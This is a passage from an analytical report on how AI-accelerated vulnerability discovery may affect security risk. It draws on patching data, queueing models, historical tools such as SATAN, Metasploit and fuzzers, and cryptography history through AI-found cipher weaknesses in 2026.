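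The median time to repair a machine stayed at 9 days and the mean fell from 32 days to 24, even though the number of cases rose by 78 percent. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports Verizon's suggestion that repair that depends on human approval may have a maximum speed, which it calls a "speed of light". About 60 percent of cases were still open a week after detection in each of the four years studied. Qualys sells automated patching, so it benefits from the view that manual patching has reached its limit. Its customers have bought a tool to find unpatched machines, so organisations without one are probably slower.

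The delay depends heavily on the type of machine. Qualys examined 52 flaws with known first-attack dates, a sample that it concedes may lean towards famous cases. The median repair time for laptops and desktops was consistently under 14 days, because organisations already patch them automatically. The median was 232 days for one flaw in Cisco network equipment and 125 days for one in the WebLogic application server. Attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after disclosure, before most defenders had patched it.

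US federal agencies now face much shorter deadlines. A June directive from CISA (2026) ranks flaws by whether the affected machine is open to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four criteria, agencies must fix it within three days. At one large agency, 1 percent of flaws fell into this group and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who once ran CISA's list of flaws under attack, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline. Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to comply, and the rules don't cover flaws without a patch, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

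Patching times also matter for only some breaches, since a faster patch doesn't stop an attacker who uses a stolen password. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 percent of the breaches in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

### When the repair queue fills up

The median organisation in Verizon's study had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch in 2025, up from 11. Faghani models what happens when AI increases such a load. Confirmed flaws join a queue, and a team repairs them at a limited rate μ. The queue stays bounded only if flaws join it more slowly than μ on average over the long run. In the short run, the search can speed up by a factor of at most

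k = μ / (θ·λ·U)

before the queue starts to grow, where U is the number of undiscovered flaws, λ is the share of them that searchers find each month without AI, and θ is the share of finds that need repair.

In the earlier example, programmers add 10 flaws a month and searchers find 10 percent of a pool of 100 each month. Suppose every flaw found needs repair and the team can repair 20 a month, so k is 2. If AI triples the search rate, searchers at first find 30 flaws a month. The repair queue grows to about 10 flaws in a little over two months, then clears a little over five months from the start, because the pool of undiscovered flaws is shrinking. If AI also triples the rate at which programmers add flaws, searchers keep finding 30 a month and the queue grows by 10 a month indefinitely.

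Faghani adds two ways a full queue does damage. When more reports arrive than people can assess, serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. And if attackers write exploits faster, each flaw is exposed for more of the time it waits. If a flaw takes 43 days to repair and 30 days to exploit, attackers can use it for 13 days. If AI cuts the exploit time to 3 days, they can use it for 40.

The model probably overstates the harm from discovery because it counts risk only from flaws in the queue, although real attackers can find undiscovered flaws for themselves. Under that assumption, finding more flaws can hardly help. The model is more persuasive about capacity, since a team that receives more work than it can finish will fall behind under any assumptions.

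Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems, using invented parameters. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, and with discovery at eight times the normal rate, doubling repair capacity gave a lower risk score (0.66) than dividing the network into separate segments (0.83). Doing both gave 0.62. The paper's abstract suggests the opposite, that segmentation can do more than faster repair to stop break-ins spreading in such networks.

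### When attackers attract more attackers

In an October 2026 paper, Cosandal and colleagues assume that attackers find flaws independently. Programmers create flaws at random at an average rate γ. Defenders discover each flaw after a random delay, at rate δ, and repair flaws in order of discovery at rate μ. Because new flaws use up some repair capacity, the effective patching rate is μ − γ. Each attacker working on a flaw attracts others at rate λ and leaves after using it, at rate θ, so the number of attackers on an unpatched flaw grows at the net rate λ − θ.

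The expected number of attacks on a flaw before it is patched is finite only if the attacker growth rate is below both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. In the paper's baseline, attacker growth is 0.15, discovery is 0.25 and effective patching is 0.20, which gives an average of 34 attacks per flaw. Doubling the capabilities of both sides raises discovery to 0.50 and effective patching to 1.20, but it also raises attacker growth to 0.55, above the discovery rate. The chance that a flaw is still undiscovered after time t then falls as e^(−0.50t), while the number of attackers on it grows as e^(0.55t). A typical flaw is still attacked a limited number of times, but the rare flaws that stay hidden longest are attacked so often that the average is infinite.

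The infinite average in this example depends on which rates are doubled. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers attract one another but leave θ, the rate at which they finish and move on, unchanged. If AI doubled θ too, attacker growth would be only 0.30, and the average would stay finite. The infinite average also requires that attackers never lose interest. In a second version of the model, each attacker attracts fewer newcomers as time passes, and the average is always finite. But real attackers can stay interested for a long time. Criminal ransomware groups took up Follina during the slow last phase of patching, after government hackers had used it.

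The two models differ on whether finding flaws faster can do harm. In Faghani's model it can, because it fills the queue. In Cosandal and colleagues' model it always helps, because a flaw that defenders discover sooner exists for less time, and the long-run flow into the queue depends only on how fast programmers create flaws. But their model assumes the system has already settled, and a powerful new tool uncovers many old flaws at once. Faghani's model therefore fits the first months after the tool's release better, and Cosandal and colleagues' model fits the years after that. In both models, the queue grows without limit if programmers create flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

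### The slowest adopters

Hospitals and public utilities often cannot take systems offline to install an update. In a survey by the security firm TXOne Networks, cited by IAPS, only 15 percent of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment installed patches at least monthly. Nearly half cited a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share feared downtime. Some of this equipment is so old that its maker no longer issues patches, so finding a flaw in it helps attackers but does not lead to a fix the owner can install.

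Repairs to embedded devices such as routers and firewalls can also be slow. Tenable (2025) analysed 17 flaws in devices at the edge of company networks and found that repairs were often delayed by months. Many of these devices cannot run ordinary security software, so an intruder may go unnoticed. Kutscher describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that attackers install on network equipment. It has stayed hidden for nearly 400 days and routinely survives standard clean-up. Patching a device that attackers have already entered therefore does not make it safe.

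These late adopters account for much of the total exposure. Linear interpolation between Qualys' figures for the year to October 2025 gives an average of about 70 days of exposure per machine in the first year after CISA lists a flaw, with about three quarters of that after the fourth week. Patching had almost stopped near the end of that first year. The share of machines still vulnerable fell only from 9.7 percent on day 280 to 9.0 percent on day 364, which left about 47 million cases open. Some of these cases are less dangerous than others, since a firewall may shield the machine. But if that 9 percent stays in service unpatched, it adds another 33 days to the average exposure every year.

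## What did scanners, fuzzers and published exploits do to risk?

People argued about tools that find or exploit software flaws long before AI could do the work. Since the 1990s, researchers have published scanners, fuzzers and ready-made exploits, and critics have warned that attackers would benefit most. If these tools raised risk and later lowered it, both changes should have happened by now, though perhaps no one recorded them.

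### SATAN

A scanner is a program that probes machines on a network for known weaknesses. In April 1995, the security researchers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released a scanner called SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks) for free on the internet. It checked services such as file sharing and email, listed the weak points it found and explained how to fix them. Two years earlier, their paper *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it* had argued that administrators should examine their own networks as an intruder would.

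The press expected the release of SATAN to do serious harm. *Quotes about SATAN*, a page on Farmer's website, includes the Oakland Tribune's comparison of the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses". Silicon Graphics fired Farmer a few days before the release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sun Hires Satan Software Designer* (1995).

The Independent reported that SATAN looked only for flaws that others had already published, but that only dedicated administrators knew where to find the information. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helped sites respond to break-ins, thought SATAN raised the threat to any site that had not fixed these flaws, because it made them easy to locate. It also warned that someone could modify SATAN to break into machines as well as scan them.

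Farmer and Venema let CERT examine a version of SATAN before the release. CERT then published a list of the flaws SATAN looked for, with advice on closing them, and recommended free tools that administrators could use in the meantime, including an older scanner called ISS. This gave defenders some warning, but the first version of SATAN could itself open a hole in the machine running it. CERT's *REVISED SATAN Vulnerability* explained that the next version closed this hole.

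The best record of what followed is Howard's (1997) doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, which reconstructed 4,299 incidents from CERT's files. SATAN appears in 21 of them and ISS in 93. The files hold 789 reports for 1993, 1,280 for 1994 and 1,277 for 1995. Reports peaked at about 140 a month in early 1994 and averaged about 100 a month by the middle of 1995, so the surge that newspapers had predicted does not appear in them.

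That is weak evidence that SATAN was harmless. CERT's staff did not record attackers' tools systematically, and many Unix programs kept too few logs for a victim to notice a scan. The records also stop at the end of 1995, less than nine months after the release. Comparing 1995 with 1994 makes 1995 look calmer than it was, because a few very large incidents in February 1994 pushed activity far above its usual level. Howard's daily count of sites involved in successful break-ins spiked again in June 1995, two months after SATAN came out. The timing alone does not show that SATAN caused the spike, but it makes the flat annual total less reassuring.

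In late 1996, Farmer used SATAN to measure how well defenders were doing. He surveyed about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks, newspapers and US federal agencies, and about 500 randomly chosen machines. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reported that nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites had potentially serious flaws, about twice the rate among the random machines. The journalist Simson Garfinkel (1996) reported in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* that 31 percent of the prominent sites were highly vulnerable and another 34 percent somewhat vulnerable. Nearly 36 percent of the bank sites had widely known holes that would let an intruder change their pages, although banks usually kept customers' financial records on separate machines.

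Farmer used only SATAN, at a modest setting, and a few simple extra tests. So twenty months after SATAN's release, most of these sites still had holes that a free program could find, which fits a long adoption lag. *Shall we dust Moscow?* estimates in its introduction that more intrusive methods would have raised the share of sites with serious flaws to between 70 and 80 percent. We can't tell from the survey whether the sites were safer than in early 1995, because Farmer knew of no earlier survey like it.

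### Metasploit and ready-made exploits

SATAN reported security holes but did not exploit them. Metasploit, which the researcher H. D. Moore launched in 2003, supplies working exploits that a user can combine with a choice of payloads, the code that runs on the victim's machine after the break-in. Its supporters argue that an administrator cannot be sure a patch works without trying the attack, and that a vendor cannot dismiss a flaw once anyone can demonstrate it. Critics reply that it lets people break into systems with attacks they could never have written. Both descriptions proved accurate, since professional testers and criminals both rely on Metasploit.

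Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* cites the most relevant measurement, which predates Metasploit. Browne and colleagues studied how attacks on a flaw develop after disclosure. Attackers broke into relatively few systems while they had only a description of the flaw, but intrusions rose dramatically once a tool for exploiting it became available. The cumulative number of intrusions grew roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure. If attackers broke into 100 systems in the first month, this rule gives 200 by the end of the fourth month and 300 by the end of the ninth, so the monthly number falls from 100 to about 20.

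This supports the critics' claim that risk rose at first, at least for individual flaws. It does not show how much of the harm came from publishing the tools, since attackers could have written exploits and shared them privately. The benefit is even harder to measure, because nobody records the break-ins that testers prevented by finding a flaw first.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzers send a program random or malformed input to make it fail. Some of these failures come from errors that an attacker can exploit, so a fuzzer can find flaws without a list of known ones. In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that random input crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of the Unix utilities they tested. Fuzzing suited attackers because it can run unattended and doesn't require the program's source code. Anthropic has cited fuzzers as a precedent for its AI vulnerability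 finders.

Defenders now use fuzzing on a scale that few attackers could match. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Google reports that by May 2025 it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

The timing of these finds may matter more than their number. Google said in an early report on OSS-Fuzz that the service often found a flaw within hours of a programmer introducing it. A flaw that developers fix that quickly may never reach users, so no one has to install a patch for it. Fuzzing of this kind slows the rate at which new code adds to Faghani's pool of undiscovered flaws. It also avoids most of the delay between finding a flaw and protecting the last machine.

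Fuzzing has not found every flaw. In 2024 OSS-Fuzz found a memory error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that had probably been there for two decades. Fuzzing a program requires fuzz targets, small pieces of code that pass the generated input to a particular function. According to The Hacker News (2024), Google said that the existing targets, all written by people, could not have found this flaw. Google had begun using language models to write more targets, and the new ones reached over 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. A fuzzer may also run a line of code without ever trying the input that makes that line fail.

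Google has begun attaching AI-written patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports to spare maintainers some of the extra repair work, Kilian and Ingram announced in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026). Google engineers review these patches before sending them, at least during the trial period.

The case that risk later fell is stronger for fuzzers than for SATAN, because thousands of repairs are on record. But the number of repairs does not measure attacks. Many of the bugs fuzzers find can crash a program without letting an intruder read or change anything, and attackers might never have found some of the others. Data on the early risk are missing altogether, because attackers did not publish what their own fuzzers found.

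### Does finding flaws use them up?

Rescorla, whose doubts about flaw-finding came up earlier, used data on published vulnerabilities to test whether repairs shrink the supply of flaws.

The argument starts with a single flaw that a well-meaning researcher finds first. If the researcher keeps quiet, nobody attacks it. When the vendor announces the flaw and releases a patch, attacks begin, rise as word spreads, and fade as people patch or attackers lose interest. For this flaw alone, disclosure causes a temporary rise in attacks at best, because there were none before. It reduces harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw and used it in secret.

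Let C_pub be the cost of attacks after disclosure, C_priv the cost of secret attacks before it, and p_r the probability that someone else finds the flaw. Disclosing costs C_pub for certain. Keeping quiet costs nothing if the flaw stays hidden and C_priv + C_pub if an attacker finds it. Disclosure is therefore better only if

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, disclosure reduces expected damage only if p_r, the probability of rediscovery, exceeds 1/1.25, or 80 percent. Rescorla assumed that only attackers would rediscover a vulnerability. That assumption favours disclosure, because a second well-meaning finder does no harm.

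To estimate p_r, Rescorla looked at how fast people found the flaws in a given version of a program. If the flaws are running out, the number found each quarter should decline. The data came from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. The main test covered Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, with 39 to 111 flaws each. None of the four had a statistically significant decline. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999.

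These tests had little power to detect an improvement. The fitted trend was downward for three of the four programs and all four years, but the standard errors were large. For Red Hat, the number of flaws found per quarter fell by about 0.63 each quarter, with a standard error of 0.42. Rescorla concluded only that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

The uncertainty greatly affects the decision. In the exponential model that Rescorla fitted, the chance of rediscovery within a time t is 1 − e^(−t/θ), where θ is the average time until someone finds a flaw. He estimated θ at 9.46 quarters for flaws introduced in 1999, which gives a 34 percent chance of rediscovery within a year. For Solaris he estimated 48.5 quarters (with a standard error of 34.8), which gives an 8 percent chance. The chance of rediscovery passes the example's 80 percent threshold after just under four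 years with the first estimate and almost twenty years with the second, and few programs stay in use that long.

Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006, in *Milk or Wine*, with better data on one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced each vulnerability through the source code to find when it entered and when someone fixed it. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already present in the first version studied.

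Reports of those original flaws fell by almost 60 percent, from 51 in the first three years to 21 in the last three, based on Ozment and Schechter's count by release and about two releases a year. But the decline was slow, and they estimated that the median lifetime of an original flaw was at least 2.6 years. New code also kept adding flaws. With those included, reports fell by only a third between the same periods, from 67 to 45.

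In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable over time, although newer code was not necessarily more secure than older code. Together, these studies answer Rescorla's doubt for software whose developers work hard to find and repair flaws, but not for neglected software. Ozment and Schechter picked OpenBSD partly because it was a favourable case.

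Both sides also had to infer security from reports, and the number of reports depends on how hard people look. Ozment and Schechter could not measure the searchers' effort or skill, so a decline in reports may mean that few flaws are left or that researchers have moved on to something else. It is just as easy to mistake a rise in reports for worsening security. The count for OpenSSL rose because the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 brought it new attention, and its developers then found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016.

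### Deadlines and the surge after disclosure

Rescorla compared disclosing a flaw with keeping it secret. In practice, a researcher can also tell the vendor privately and set a date for going public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when to release AI models, describes how Arora and co-authors modelled this choice. In their model, a coordinator sets the deadline and the vendor then decides when to patch. The best deadline gives the vendor enough time to write a patch but not enough to neglect the problem.

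An example with invented numbers shows why the length of a disclosure deadline matters. Suppose a vendor can write a patch in 60 days but would take 180 without a deadline. Each day that the flaw is secret and unpatched causes users 1 unit of harm, because a few attackers may have found it independently. Each day that it is public and unpatched causes 10. A 30-day deadline then causes 330 units of harm, 30 while the flaw is secret and 300 after it is published. A 60-day deadline causes 60, and no deadline causes 180. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

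The result depends on attackers not already knowing about the flaw. If each day the flaw is kept secret also causes 10 units of harm, because attackers quickly find it on their own, then immediate disclosure and a 60-day deadline both cause 600 units, and the head start has no benefit. Landolt and colleagues list two further conditions: vendors must patch faster than attackers rediscover the flaw, and turning a patch into an exploit must take attackers long enough for users to install the patch first. They argue that AI is weakening all three conditions.

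Two empirical studies looked at attacks directly. Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011) analysed security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. Attacks on immediately disclosed flaws began sooner and reached slightly more of the targets than attacks on flaws that researchers had first reported privately, but there were slightly fewer attacks in total. The study did not assign flaws to the two groups at random, so the flaws themselves may also have differed.

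Bilge and Dumitras, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited flaws not yet publicly disclosed. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had been using for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

These two numbers have opposite effects on Rescorla's inequality. Rescorla had reported estimates that attackers could keep a flaw to themselves for about a month. If they can do so for ten months, secret attacks do more harm than Rescorla assumed and disclosure looks better. But the jump in volume increases the harm from public attacks, and would outweigh everything else if every attack did equal damage. The damage probably isn't equal, since someone with a secret exploit can choose valuable victims and avoid attention, while much of the later volume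 is indiscriminate. The data also include only the 18 flaws whose attacks eventually came to light, so they omit any attack that nobody detected.

### Is the whole path on record anywhere?

No series described here shows a full rise and fall in attacks, and none comes with a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The closest is the surge and decline in attacks after a single flaw is disclosed, but those attacks started near zero. The OpenBSD data show a lasting decline, but in reported flaws rather than attacks, and without an earlier rise. They also lack a comparison system whose developers left the flaws unrepaired. We can reasonably conclude that publishing a flaw or an exploit often brings attacks forward, and that persistent repair can reduce the supply of flaws. It is plausible that the second effect eventually outweighed the first, but nobody has measured this.

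The older data are particularly hard to interpret because the internet was growing. Howard found that incident reports rose every year from 1989 to 1994 but fell relative to the number of machines online. Break-ins that gave an attacker full control of a machine grew at a rate about 19 percent below the growth in machines. Howard estimated that a typical machine was involved in an incident about once in 45 years, a hazard rate of about 0.022 a year. If that rate halves while the number of machines grows tenfold, each owner is safer, but there are still five times as many incidents.

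Dividing by the number of machines does not remove the problem, because if new users rarely reported break-ins to CERT, the rate per machine would fall without anyone becoming safer. The trend also depends on the kind of harm. Incidents such as theft of information and denial of service, in which an attacker blocks access to a system, grew about 9 percent a year faster than the number of machines. The number of affected sites relative to the size of the internet had been falling since 1990, five years before SATAN. SATAN's effect should therefore be judged against a continued fall after 1995, which it could have slowed without causing a visible rise.

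Survivorship bias is another problem. SATAN, Metasploit and fuzzers are the usual precedents because defenders adopted them, so a list of famous dual-use tools leaves out most of the tools that helped only attackers. One such tool, rootkit, appears in 68 of Howard's incidents, more than three times as many as SATAN. It combined a program that captured network traffic with others that hid the intruder and kept a way back in. Defenders never found a use for it that made it respectable, and people rarely cite it as evidence that attack tools turn out well.

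## What does the history of cryptography show?

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to prove who sent it. Advances in the field can produce stronger encryption, which protects anyone who adopts it, including criminals, or new ways to break encryption, which endanger everyone who relies on a weak scheme until they replace it. The US government has tried to restrict both kinds of advance since the 1970s, and some of the harm from those restrictions took decades to appear.

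### Restricting strong encryption

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's communications. It had little competition from universities until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, a practical system that relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number.

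In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing cryptography research might violate arms export law. Stanford's lawyers doubted that they could protect Hellman's students, so Hellman presented the students' papers at a conference that October. The government prosecuted nobody. In 1981 a panel convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication, and some did.

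Controls on products lasted longer. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export software only with keys of about 40 bits. An n-bit key has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days using idle computers.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt phone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to police who had legal authority for a wiretap. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that a user could forge the data field that police needed to identify the right key. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the field, so about one random forgery in 65,536 would pass. Few people bought the chip, and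 the government gave up on it.

The US National Research Council reviewed the whole policy in its 1996 report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Most members of its committee had security clearances and heard the classified arguments for restriction. The committee accepted that wider encryption would hinder some investigations and some foreign intelligence work, but judged that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. Nobody had measured the advantages or the disadvantages, so this was an expert judgement, and it came long before phones encrypted their contents by default.

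The police have a serious case against encryption they can't break. A wiretap warrant is of little use if officers can't decrypt what they intercept, and statistics on computer break-ins do not count the victims of crimes that police might have stopped. In 2020, French and Dutch police got into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network with many criminal customers. Europol later credited the operation with more than 6,500 arrests, which suggests how much crime the encryption had hidden. The harm from hidden crime does not fade as defenders catch up, so encryption lastingly increases this kind of harm while lastingly reducing others.

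But police hacked EncroChat's phones without needing a built-in key that someone else could steal. Intruders can use built-in access too. In 2024 US officials found that Chinese state hackers had entered American phone companies' networks, and the press reported that the hackers had reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised the public to use encrypted messaging.

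The export rules also weakened web security 15 years after the government largely dropped them, because web servers had kept support for the weak export ciphers so that old foreign browsers could still connect. In March 2015 researchers published the FREAK attack. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could request a 512-bit export-grade RSA key from the server, and a flaw in many browsers made them accept it. Factoring the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and the attacker could then read the traffic. More than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

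Two months later, the Logjam attack did much the same to Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on keys. It affected about 8 percent of the million most popular websites. Most of the affected servers shared a single 512-bit prime, so after a week of preparation the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. The restriction therefore produced the reverse of a hump, since it may have helped American intelligence in the 1990s but left internet users, including Americans, with a weakness in 2015.

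### A secret that lasted sixteen years

In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, or DES. By 1974 its designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a general way of attacking ciphers. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. If some differences between the encrypted versions occur more often than they would by chance, they reveal part of the key.

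IBM and the NSA both knew about differential cryptanalysis when IBM designed DES. IBM strengthened the cipher against it but did not explain why. DES designer Don Coppersmith wrote in 1994 that the team had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because the method worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the American lead in cryptography. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it in 1990. Their best attack on the full DES needed 2^47 chosen messages, too many to be a practical danger.

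Keeping the attack secret did little harm to DES users, because DES was already designed to resist it. Designers of other ciphers knew neither the attack nor the defence. The Japanese company NTT introduced a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir's method easily broke its eight-round version. Until the method was published, anyone who relied on such a cipher was exposed to the few organisations that knew it. The secrecy lowered risk for some people and raised it for others, and the NSA, whose job includes reading foreign messages, benefited from both effects.

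Other mathematical secrets have lasted less than sixteen years. Clifford Cocks, at the British agency GCHQ, worked out the equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before the public inventors did. These examples can't show how long such secrets typically last, because we know of them through someone eventually rediscovering the idea and a government then admitting to having had it first.

### MD5, and a warning that people ignored

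A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Digital signatures normally sign the fingerprint, so anyone who can create a collision between a harmless file and a malicious one can move a valid signature from the first to the second. MD5, a hash function from 1991, was widely used when Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced in 2004 that they could produce collisions for it. In 2008 another team used MD5 collisions to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website.

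Yet a Microsoft licensing service kept signing with MD5. In 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, spy software that spread across local networks by posing as a Windows update with a forged Microsoft signature. Flame's certificate dated from 2010. The Washington Post attributed Flame to the United States and Israel.

The cryptanalyst Marc Stevens found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the collision attack. They had expertise of their own and might have managed without Wang's 2004 paper. Its publication gave defenders more than five years of warning before that certificate, but nobody acted on it in this part of Microsoft's systems.

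### What AI found in 2026

Finding a weakness in a cryptographic scheme does the least harm before anyone depends on it. HAWK, a digital signature method, was at that stage in the summer of 2026. It was a candidate in a competition for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The competition was run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find a much faster attack on HAWK, which two years of expert review had missed. The researcher guiding the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

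The model also attacked reduced versions of three ciphers. A cipher such as AES, the world's most widely used, repeats one scrambling step, called a round, many times. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has.

| Target | Part attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Whole scheme, at a small key size | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations |
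| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | Needs 2^105 chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster, but still impractical |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 message pairs | Under 2^30 messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 message pairs | Practical recovery of the key |

None of these attacks threatened a system in use. The attack on HAWK-256 reduced the work needed to break it by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but remove much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency. The HAWK and AES results cost roughly $100,000 each in computing. The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

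The next discoveries concerned cryptography that people already use. On December 2 the NSA (2026) advised the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some current systems. The NSA and two other federal offices issued a joint statement the same day, in which the NSA assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said on December 5 that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years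 earlier than they had previously planned.

They have not named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the available hints. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web. Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack that takes less work than a scheme's designers promised, even if nobody could carry it out. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs have not cracked the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

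The discovery has some independent support. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Because of the secrecy, outsiders still can't judge how long they have to respond.

Separate results that Anthropic published on November 30 caused some confusion. They concern lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the proposed attack needs a quantum computer of astronomical size and does not improve attacks by ordinary computers. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in its standards.

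When a cryptographic algorithm has a mathematical weakness, users have to replace the whole algorithm, and both ends of a connection must support the new one. The NSA warns that some devices check their own software with an algorithm that owners may never be able to change, so owners may have to replace the hardware.

The move to post-quantum cryptography also carries a step risk, meaning a risk from the transition itself. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's advice to move quickly because the new algorithms are all relatively new. One former candidate, SIKE, survived years of review before researchers broke it in about an hour on a laptop. Many systems therefore combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker must break both. This helps less if the old method is already weak. Soghoian adds that a rushed migration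 could take important systems down.

### Why old recordings stay dangerous

When a browser connects to a bank, each side sends the other a public value, and both compute the same secret key. An eavesdropper can store these values along with the encrypted traffic. If someone later learns to solve the mathematical problem that protects the key, the eavesdropper can compute the key and read the conversation. The bank may have switched to better encryption by then, but that doesn't protect the stored copy. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

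In the 1940s the Soviet Union reused pages of secret key material that were safe only if used once. It had stopped by the end of the decade, but American codebreakers in the Venona project kept working through the stored messages until 1980.

Signatures mostly do not have this problem, because a forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts the old scheme. Migrating to a new scheme therefore largely ends the danger.

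The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for encrypted data. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years until migration is complete, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years, so x is 10. Officials in the United States and elsewhere want to complete the upgrade by 2031, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). If the hospital finishes at the end of that year, y is 5, counting from the end of 2026. If attackers can break the old encryption at the end of 2038, z is 12, and x + y exceeds it by 3. Three years of traffic are then at risk, because everything recorded between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031 will still be sensitive when attackers can read it. If the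 hospital instead migrated by the middle of 2027, as the two AI companies plan to, x + y would be 10.5 and none of its recorded traffic would be at risk.

An earlier break leaves more traffic exposed, even if migration is fast. If z is 4, the 2031 migration leaves 11 years of traffic exposed. Migrating by mid-2027 cuts the total to 6.5 years, but no migration can protect the 6 years of traffic that attackers may have recorded before the end of 2026.

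Nobody knows z, so it makes more sense to assign the break a hazard rate. At an invented rate of 0.05 a year, the chance that the break comes early enough to expose any of the hospital's data is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 15), or 53 percent, if the hospital migrates in 2031, and 41 percent if it migrates in mid-2027. The expected amount of exposed traffic falls by a larger proportion, from about 4.4 years' worth to 2.3. Either way, the hospital remains at risk for 10 years after it migrates, until the last traffic recorded before the migration stops being sensitive.

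The relevant date for z is when some attacker has the method, which may be long before it becomes public. For differential cryptanalysis, using the date of public knowledge would have given a misleading z for sixteen years.

### The dispute over pausing research

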